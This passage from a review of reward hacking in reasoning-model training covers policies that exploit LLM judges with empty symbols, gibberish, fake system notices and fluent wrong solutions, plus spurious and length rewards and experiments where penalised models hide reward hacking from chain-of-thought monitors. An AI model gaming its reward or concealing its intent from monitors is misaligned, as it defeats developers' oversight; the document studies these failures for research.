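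On DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned judge diverged from GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy after about 450 iterations. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed. The table reports the best version from before the collapse, so the collapsed policy was less accurate than the table shows.

Tests on fixed text would not have predicted which judge would fail during training. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 questions. The fine-tuned judge accepted bare symbols more often than the untuned one (29.5% against 23.6%), but accepted gibberish about half as often (10.6% against 20.8%). They suggest the policy was too weak to discover the untuned judge's flaws.

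Their comparison also has a confound, because the fine-tuned judge was given the question and the untuned one was not. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can make a judge far more likely to accept an empty reply, so the prompt, rather than the fine-tuning, may account for some of the difference. The prompt probably also explains why Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the main kinds of fake answer here but two-thirds of the empty replies in the other study.

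One judge, xVerify, did well in both tests. It outputs a verdict without reasoning first, and it accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers of each main kind. In a training run, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and accuracy did not collapse.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

A judge's flaw does no harm in training until the policy writes something that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a number they call exposure, the expected count of rewarded answers of a given kind in each training step:

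exposure = answers per step × share of answers that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, 2.46% of them are a lone "{", and the judge accepts "{" on 69% of questions. The exposure, meaning the expected number of "{" answers the judge accepts per step, is then 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69, or about 4.3.

They tested whether a policy first exploits the pattern with the highest exposure. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely writes empty answers unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the 14 patterns on their list, so they planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by fake ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that a pattern that judges readily accepted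 was common in one version and rare in another.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, with seven judges, and 33 of the runs started from a planted policy. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge had risen by five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two. In five of the 12, it was neither.

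The false-positive rate is still useful for separating all the exploited patterns from the unexploited ones. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, it had an AUC of 0.937, close to exposure's 0.974. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUC of 0.379, worse than chance.

Planting fake answers in a quarter of the fine-tuning data is extreme, so they ran six more experiments with two patterns each, planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often, and recorded their predictions before training. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six experiments. The table shows one run from each pair.

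| Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
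| Fake system notice demanding acceptance | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the main runs predicts that exploitation begins at about step 138 for a pattern with an exposure of 2, and at about step 68 for one with an exposure of 4. In the six later runs, it began somewhat earlier than predicted but within the stated margins.

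The first pattern a policy exploits is sometimes replaced by another. In the run shown in the first two rows of the table, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by step 300. Once most answers in a group use "{", the group's average reward approaches the judge's acceptance rate for "{", so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can score above average. That pattern can take over only if the policy still produces it. In the second pair of rows, the judge accepted the claim about theorems more often, but the policy had stopped producing it, so the first pattern remained. In two further runs, blocking the winning pattern by rule delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy switched to another.

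These results explain the puzzle that Huang and colleagues left open. Lyu and colleagues trained the same planted policies against the same two 1.5-billion-parameter judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted the exact string "{" on 63% of questions, and the untuned judge accepted it on 13%. With hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the untuned judge in one run, the only run with that judge in which any pattern's exposure was high enough. Averaging over many kinds of symbol had hidden the difference between the judges.

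All 12 cases of exploitation occurred among the 21 planted runs on hard questions. None occurred in the 12 runs on easy questions, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4. One reason, described earlier, is that GRPO gives a rare accepted answer more weight on a hard question. Another is that a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. These judges accepted almost two-thirds of all answers to easy questions, so a pattern accepted 60% of the time received no more reward than an honest attempt.

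Because Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns, their experiment provides limited evidence about ordinary policies. In four runs without planted patterns, three against the most vulnerable judge and one against the fine-tuned judge, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Empty answers did appear without planting in the runs of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, but nobody measured exposure before those runs. Both groups used a larger policy than Lyu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per batch, 32 times as many, which gives a rare pattern more chances to appear. The method also covers only patterns that the developer has thought to list.

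### Fluent solutions that are wrong

A judge without a reference answer has to find any errors itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's acceptance rate on test answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the reward was for matching the correct answer instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

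Accuracy was so low because the required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model could reason, it got about 84% right, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only nine points. This gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a lenient judge can't overstate accuracy by much when the policy is usually right.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied the same failure in policies that write out their reasoning, trained with GRPO against separate, fixed judges. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw the problem and the solution and answered Yes or No, and the reward was a rescaled version of its preference for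 Yes. The study covered 12 pairings of policy and judge, six of which appear in the table. The last two columns refer to the policy's answers to 200 problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | Accepted, at start and step 150 | Correct, at start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
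| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69%, 90% | 61%, 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings in which Wang recorded it. Accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges, and its average over repeated runs rose by no more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings, even at the most favourable point in training.

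Wang repeated the recipe with a reward for correct answers to check whether it could teach these policies anything. After 150 steps, the larger policy had gained 0.054 on 500 problems, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller one had gained 0.022, which is compatible with no gain. The lack of progress can therefore be attributed to the judge only for the larger policy, and even there the contrast is modest. On the smaller set of 200 problems, the larger policy's peak gain was 0.055 with the correct-answer reward and as much as 0.037 with a judge's verdicts as the reward. The falls in accuracy under weak judges are much clearer evidence of harm.

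One accepted answer was to a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge, Qwen2.5 7B, gave this solution 0.82 out of 1. The invented train solution has the same kind of error, with three correct intervals followed by a wrong total.

With the help of a language model, Wang read 220 answers that the judges had accepted but the automatic check had marked wrong. In 127 of them the first error was a faulty plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 a misread quantity. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the strong Qwen judge as under the weak ones.

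Neither stock phrases nor added length explains why the judges accepted these answers. In 11 of the 12 pairings, accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than rejected wrong ones, for example 124 tokens against 146. Zhou also found that accepted wrong answers became shorter with training. Wang did see one change in surface form, which was that policies under a Llama judge replaced the answer format they had learned with "The answer is", a common phrasing in Llama models' own output. In one run, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format and 81% of those in the old one. This is a single comparison made after the fact, and the answers may have differed in other ways.

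This kind of exploitation did not have to be planted. When training began with the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5 3B judge, about 76% of the policy's answers were wrong, and the judge accepted about 27% of those. About 13 of the 64 answers in each step, or one in five, were therefore wrong but accepted. By comparison, the leading patterns in Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern experiments earned about four rewards from 256 answers.

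A second judge catches only some of the errors. Zhou took the policy's wrong answers from before and after training and rescored them with judges that weren't used in training. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48% to 57%. Requiring judges from three families to agree still let 55% through. Wang measured such shifts as a share of the distance from a judge's initial false-positive rate to 100%. By that measure, Zhou's shift for Llama is 0.17. Wang found a comparable shift of 0.07 to 0.36 in a Llama judge on errors learned against the two stronger Qwen judges, but almost none on errors learned against the weakest. Stronger judges seem to share more of their blind spots with other judges than weak ones do.

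Changing the judging procedure worked better in Zhou's tests. When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a proposed answer evidently influenced the recomputation. This result need not contradict the suspicion of Zhao and colleagues that large judges fail because they solve the question themselves. Those judges apparently compared their own answer with the reference and ignored the policy's, whereas Zhou's judge compared its own answer with the policy's. The method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of these problems, and on harder ones it would reject correct answers that it could not reproduce.

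### Rising accuracy without new ability

In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings of policy and judge, the policy's accuracy on its training samples rose early in training, but its accuracy on new problems did not. With the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5 7B judge, accuracy on the training samples rose from 23% to 47%. A developer who checked those samples against an answer key would have concluded that training with the judge was making the policy better at mathematics.

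The two figures come from different ways of generating answers. Training uses random samples, whereas Wang's evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the policy always takes the most probable token. Suppose a policy asked the train question answers 155 in 40% of its random samples and scatters the rest over many wrong answers. Greedy decoding will usually give 155. If training concentrates the probabilities until 90% of the samples are 155, sampled accuracy more than doubles and greedy accuracy stays the same. Wang calls this sampling sharpening. It makes the policy's most common answer more common, so if that answer had been 145, which is wrong, sampled accuracy would have fallen.

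To test this explanation, Wang measured the sampled and greedy accuracy of the step-50 policies on the same 200 new problems. For the larger policy with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, sampled accuracy had risen 23 points from 33.5%, while greedy accuracy had changed by 3.5 points, within the margin of error. For the smaller policy with the same judge, sampled accuracy had changed by 13 points and greedy accuracy by 0.4. Two other pairings with rising curves gave the same result.

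Most of the larger policy's gain came from problems that greedy decoding had already solved. Sampled accuracy rose from 49% to 79% on those problems and from 12% to 22% on the rest. The policy may therefore have learned something as well, but not enough to detectably change its greedy answers.

Sharpening alone does not show that a policy is exploiting its judge. The policies trained on correct answers also showed it at step 50, and the larger one did not improve under greedy decoding until later. Because of sharpening, even a trusted answer key can mislead a developer who applies it only to training samples.

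### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

There are two competing explanations for how quickly and how far a policy exploits its judge. The first is that exploitation depends on the gap in ability between them, so a judge is safe as long as it is well ahead of the policy. The second is that exploitation depends on the judge's own quality, whichever policy it is judging. They lead to different advice, because under the first, a judge that is safe today becomes unsafe as policies improve.

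Wang measured the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, both taken before training. Wang measured exploitation as the rise in the judge's false-positive rate, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. If a judge starts by accepting 20% of wrong answers and ends up accepting 60%, the fraction is 0.5. Before most of the runs, Wang chose two comparisons in which the judge-policy pairing with the larger gap had the weaker judge.

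| Pairing | Gap | Steps until the fraction reaches 0.5 | Average fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

Exploitation was faster and went further in the first row than in the second, and in the third row than in the fourth. If the gap between judge and policy determined how exploitation went, both comparisons would have shown the opposite. After Wang corrected for answers that the automatic check had misread, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge also ended up at about the same level against both policies, although it was much further ahead of the smaller one.

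Across all 12 pairings, the final extent of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, and the interval included zero. Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less, but size predicted exploitation poorly across families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, all against the smaller policy.

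This evidence favours judge quality, but 12 pairings are too few to show that AUC is a better predictor than the gap. The interval for the difference between the two correlations includes zero for both the speed and the extent of exploitation. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's log-odds minus one of two constants, so the gap and AUC largely move together. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

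The design provides even less evidence about judges weaker than the policy, where the gap account predicts the most trouble. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the policy it faced, and it solved 58.5% of the test problems against the policy's 61%, so the two were nearly equal in ability. The policy exploited it almost completely, but it did the same to the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge used for comparison, so the comparison could not have shown the smaller judge doing worse. Wang cites a separate study of judges weaker than the policy, in which weakening the judge further sped up the hacking, as either account would predict.

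AUC also doesn't fully measure judge quality. Qwen3-0.6B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC with the larger policy (0.702 and 0.697), yet the policy exploited the Qwen judge sooner and further. Wang also limits the finding to judges without special training, because Huang and colleagues had made a judge more accurate by fine-tuning it and the policy still exploited it.

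## Rewarding the length, format or wording of reasoning directly

The PRMs and judges described so far rewarded surface features by accident, but developers also reward such features on purpose, usually to make final answers easy to extract or to keep traces short. These rewards don't measure whether the reasoning is sound, so they show how much accuracy can change without that measure.

### Training on format and length alone

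A format reward gives credit for a required layout. The one used for R1-Zero, for example, checked for the right tags. A length reward depends only on the number of tokens. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* to train models on mathematics problems without using the answers.

Their format reward is 1 if a symbolic mathematics program accepts the answer as well formed, and 0 otherwise. On the train question, 145 would earn as much as 155. The length reward depends on x, the answer's length as a share of the maximum:

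- 1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5
- 1 − 2(2x − 1)² for x above 0.5

An empty answer gets 0, an answer at half the maximum length gets 1, and one at the maximum gets −1. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, an answer of 768 tokens gets 0.75 and one of 2,304 tokens gets 0.5. A well-formed answer gets the sum of the two rewards. A malformed one gets at most zero, whatever its length.

Xin and colleagues trained six models with GRPO on 17,000 problems and compared this reward with one for matching the true answers. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

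| Starting model | Untrained | True answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

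Rewarding format and length together led to higher scores than rewarding true answers on three models, and to scores one to three points lower on the others. The paper reports this as more than 90% of the performance that true answers give, but that figure compares final scores, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had 87% of the final score before training. The gain in accuracy from the format and length reward was 78% of the gain from true answers on that model and 85% on OctoThinker.

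The evidence that this reward can outperform one based on true answers is weak. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it led by 3.8 points, but more than half of that lead comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, where each model gave one answer per problem.

In roughly the first 15 steps, the format-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept pace with the run on true answers and made about 85% of the total gain. It then levelled off. Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already had from pre-training.

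Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. DeepSeek-Math-7B started at 0.3% and reached about 13% under all three rewards, which suggests that the untrained model seldom finished an answer in a form the scorer could parse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward checks, cites a finding that the way a program extracts the final answer can by itself shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. A policy that learns to write its answers in a form the program can extract will score higher even if it solves no more problems.

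The length target mattered little within a broad range. Placing the reward's peak anywhere from 40% to 80% of the maximum length gave averages between 55.4% and 57.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the peak at the maximum, answers quickly grew to the limit and were cut off, while a peak at 10% made them shrink throughout training. The reward worked because its designers picked a length at which this model could solve these problems. A reward model that learned its own length preference from labelled data might not favour such a length.

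### Gains from random rewards

Format and length correlate with correct answers, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that some models improve even when the reward has no connection with correctness. Randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward was based on true answers. They also report strong results from rewards that correlate negatively with the correct answer.

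A short calculation shows why this is odd. Let ρ⁺ be a check's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A verifier that accepts answers by coin toss accepts half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones, so its true and false positive rates are both 0.5 and J is zero. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so correct answers have zero advantage on average and the policy should learn nothing.

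This is roughly what happened in several experiments that Gupta and Joshi collected. Rad and colleagues randomly flipped the results of unit tests and found that the model did not learn at J = 0. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for some of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. With 40% flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no flips, but the model did not learn with 50% flipped.

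Shao, Li and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping. Suppose the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2 times a token's earlier probability. A rare token with a probability of 0.05 then has limits of 0.04 and 0.06. A common token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping restricts the rare token in both directions and the common one only when it falls. As a result, the policy's most frequent behaviors become more frequent.

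One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math models is working through a problem in program code without running it, which Shao, Li and colleagues call code reasoning. With spurious rewards, the share of answers that used it rose from 65% to over 90%. If answers with code are more often right, accuracy rises as they become more common. The same rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which may lack a habit that is both common and useful. Shao, Li and colleagues conclude that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

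### Later explanations

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment. Random rewards and rewards for matching incorrect majority-vote answers noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500. The same rewards had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy or lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model, improved only slightly.

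The paper attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination, meaning that the test problems appeared in the model's pre-training data. Later training could then help the model recall answers rather than work them out. Contamination may well explain part of the gain on MATH-500, but it explains the format-and-length results less well, because Xin and colleagues also report considerable gains on problems published after the Qwen2.5 models came out.

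*Reasoning or Memorization?* also notes that the base model's initial accuracy was probably too low, because the test prompts did not match those the model was used to. Putting questions into Qwen's official chat template made the base models much worse. The runs by Lv and colleagues may have the same problem. Their untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.8% on MATH-500, while Cheng and colleagues measured an average of 38.6% for the untrained model over five mathematics benchmarks. A model that starts from an artificially low score can gain a lot just by adapting to the test's format.

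*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) is closer to the clipping account. It argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over different continuations. Low entropy makes a policy more consistent, much like the sampling sharpening that Wang measured, but the policy can also settle on a poor solution. The paper therefore treats entropy as a way to stabilise training, not as a substitute for an informative reward.

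The prompt matters too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of maths questions. In one condition, an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning came before each string, and in the other the string stood alone. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Two starting models also changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers and identical random rewards. The paper's explanation is that an instruction can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

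These accounts are compatible, and no single one covers every result. For instance, the small gain for the instruction-tuned Qwen model could mean that the base model's initial score was too low, or that earlier training had already strengthened useful behaviors. Xin and colleagues still reached 55.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping disabled, so a format-and-length reward can work without the clipping bias. This result doesn't count against the clipping account of random rewards because format and length, unlike random rewards, carry information about correctness.

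### Which control runs a reward model needs

Suppose a developer trains OctoThinker-8B against a new PRM and its average accuracy rises from 18.7% to 33%. Most of this 14.3-point gain would not show that the PRM rewards sound reasoning, because the format-only reward, which does not depend on the mathematics, raised the same model's accuracy to 30.4%. At most 2.6 points need an explanation beyond layout. A reward based on true answers raised accuracy to 38.7%, so the PRM's result is about a third of the way from the format-only result to the true-answer result.

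The same comparison would be almost uninformative on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the format-only run and the run on true answers differ by only 1.4 points. A run trained with a PRM could score within that gap, or above it, by chance. Yet this model is one of the most common in research on learned rewards, and several of the studies described earlier use it. When Cheng and colleagues trained it with only a PRM, average accuracy rose by about ten points, slightly more than with an answer check. That result alone is weak evidence that the PRM's scores for individual steps produced the gain.

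To attribute a gain to a reward model's judgement, a developer needs at least three other runs from the same starting model:

- one with random rewards, to measure what the algorithm and the prompt do on their own
- one with a format reward, to measure what comes from readable answers
- one with the correct answers, to measure how much there was to learn

The runs should share their prompts, clipping range and number of steps, since all of these could change what random rewards do. For the random run, the developer can shuffle the reward model's scores among the answers to each question. This keeps the mean and standard deviation of each question's scores and removes only the link between score and answer. A single random run is not enough, because some random assignments of scores happen to favour useful behaviour.

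The run with the correct answers also helps to interpret failures, because it shows whether the problems were too hard for the policy. Tiwari and colleagues' PRM runs did not show this.

### Rewards that depend on particular words

Random errors in a reward do less harm than errors that depend on wording. Gupta and Joshi summarise a controlled experiment in which Egashira and colleagues trained policies on arithmetic tasks, using a checker altered to accept wrong answers that contained a given trigger. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an unaltered checker. With "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

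The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the policy used it at the start, much as Lyu and colleagues found for judges. Code became more common and accuracy rose in the Qwen2.5-Math runs, but a reward tied to a word for code destroyed accuracy in the arithmetic task. The coin toss never rewarded the policy more for a wrong answer than for a right one, whereas the altered checker gave it the full reward even if it didn't do the sum.

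### A reward for unreadable reasoning

Readability is harder to score than the presence of a single word because a model has to judge it. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports an experiment that reversed the usual aim and rewarded traces for not looking like human reasoning, to see whether a policy would invent a private notation that still helped it solve problems.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B. A prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each trace from 1 to 5 on mathematical content, language quality and ease of interpretation, and a formula converted the grades to an illegibility score i between 0 and 1. A factorised equation scored 0, a string of random characters scored 1, and a clear sentence about the weather scored 0.41 because it contained no mathematics. Training used GRPO with 1,024 answers per step for up to 4,000 steps, or about a billion tokens.

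In the first of four runs, the reward was 0.5 + i for a wrong answer and 0.5 + 2i for a correct one, if the format was right. The policy learned to place a long stretch of unreadable text beside an ordinary, readable solution. It got the problem right and received a high illegibility score, though the reasoning it used to solve the problem was as legible as before. This happened even though the rater had been instructed to ignore distractors and focus on the part of the text that mattered.

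The second run kept the same reward, but the rater first had to find the lines that looked most like regular mathematical reasoning and then grade only those. The policy had not fooled this rater after about 4,000 steps, whereas it had fooled the simpler one in roughly a tenth as many. It did not find a useful private notation either. It wrote much the same gibberish for every problem, and its accuracy stayed far below that of a policy with readable reasoning.

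The reward formula partly explains this. A correct, fully readable solution earns 0.5, while complete gibberish with a wrong answer earns 1.5. The policy could get most of the available reward without solving anything, and once it was writing gibberish, it had no easy way to reach a notation that worked. A third run, which gave no credit for correctness until the illegibility score passed 0.5, had the same result. In the fourth run, which gave no reward for wrong answers, the policy kept writing ordinary mathematics.

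The experiment also included a control run in which the model answered without reasoning. Accuracy with unreadable reasoning rose slowly but stayed only slightly above this control, and the gap did not grow. Most of the rise therefore probably came from the model getting better at answering directly and from overfitting, since the author measured accuracy on the training problems.

The author advises taking the negative results "with a big grain of salt". The model was weak, the training was small in scale, and the author did not search thoroughly for better settings when training against the stronger rater. A better starting point, better incentives or much more computation might have produced unreadable reasoning that works, or a way around the stronger rater. Only one of the four runs used that rater. Its result is promising for raters that must point to the passage they are grading, but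 it is too little evidence to establish that the method holds up in larger runs.

### How length penalties work

Long traces are slow and expensive to generate, so developers have a practical reason to shorten them. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that reward correct answers and also push the model towards shorter traces.

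ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens during training and then checks what remains. A response that runs over the limit usually loses its reward because the cut removes its final answer, but a response within the limit earns no extra reward for being shorter.

L1 puts a target such as 1,000 tokens into the prompt, and the reward is

c − α × |target − length|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A trace loses reward for being too short as well as for being too long.

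The group length penalty compares each answer with the others to the same question. It adds to c a multiple β of

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

For three correct answers of 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short, which removes the incentive to guess quickly. When every answer in a group is correct, length alone decides which ones training reinforces. In such a group, β cancels out if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as the weight on the Thinking Reward Model did.

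Shorter traces need not mean lower accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B separately with a reward for short reasoning and a reward for long reasoning. It grouped questions by how often the model could solve them. The short reward shortened traces at every difficulty level. Accuracy tended to rise on questions the model had solved in 25% to 50% of attempts, barely changed on the hardest questions and fell slightly on the easiest. The long reward lengthened traces at every level, but accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. These findings agree with the fine-tuning results of Hassid and colleagues.

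### What shorter traces disclose

People also read traces to find out why a model gave its answer, and a trace can lead to the right answer without revealing the reason for it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests how well a second model can detect misbehaviour from a trace, found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. It also lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitoring to become less reliable over time.

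Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by training three reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on 2,223 competition problems. They trained each model in five ways, using ThinkPrune, the group penalty, or L1 with one of three targets, which gave 15 settings.

The first, which they call faithfulness, is how much a trace helps an observer to predict the model's answers to similar questions. An observer model sees the trace for one patient, say, and predicts the diagnosis for another who differs in a single risk factor. If the observer's accuracy is a₀ without the trace and a₁ with it, the score is

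(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

An observer who improves from 70% to 80% has made a third of the possible gain, so the score is 33%.

The second, monitorability, is whether a monitor reading only the trace can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. The prompts hinted at the user's opinion, or added a line to a medical question saying that most colleagues favoured a particular option, which was wrong.

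Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened traces by about 70% and lowered the faithfulness score from 38.4% to 21%. But on Qwen3-8B, the group penalty shortened traces by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%, while ThinkPrune shortened them by 42% without lowering faithfulness. Across the settings, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.46 with the change in length, compared with 0.87 with the change in consistency, meaning how often the model repeats its most common answer to a question.

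In most settings where faithfulness fell, it fell mainly because the trained model had become less predictable, not because the trace had lost information. An observer cannot use an explanation to predict a model's answer if that answer varies from one attempt to the next. On a diabetes dataset, the original Olmo3-7B based its verdict on the patient's glucose level and gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time. After training with L1, it did so 83.5% of the time, and its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The traces still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer reliably followed it.

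Training mostly preserved monitorability. The trained models acknowledged the user's opinion or the colleagues' view about as often as before, probably because doing so takes only a sentence. Monitorability declined under very heavy compression. The decline depended on how much shorter the traces were than the same model's original ones, and a model with longer traces than another could still be much less monitorable.

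That last result helps to reconcile the study with *Monitoring Monitorability*. Even if long traces disclose more than short ones, training a model to shorten its traces may not reduce disclosure, because the model can learn to drop repetition and keep the admission. The outcome also depends on what counts as disclosure. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours option B, and the model notes in its trace that the professor may be right but that it is better to work the problem out, then answers B. This trace would pass a test that requires only a mention of the professor, but fail one that requires the model to state that the hint decided its answer. Two teams could therefore apply the same length penalty and report opposite effects on honesty. All three models in the comparison were also small, and none was trained at the scale of a commercial model.

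### Penalising what a trace says

A length penalty affects disclosure only indirectly. A developer can also penalize content directly, by having a monitor read each trace and lowering the reward when the trace discusses a forbidden shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in a test. Mentioning a shortcut is a surface feature in the sense used here, because the policy can stop mentioning the shortcut and still take it. But developers want to keep these mentions so that they can see the problem.

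In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers warned against this kind of penalty. They reported that including a monitor in the reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents if the optimisation is mild. With too much optimisation, the agents still hacked their rewards at a significant rate but hid their intent. The researchers recommended that developers consider accepting a "monitorability tax", which means giving up the short-term benefit of such a penalty to keep traces informative.

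Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives results from one such case, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

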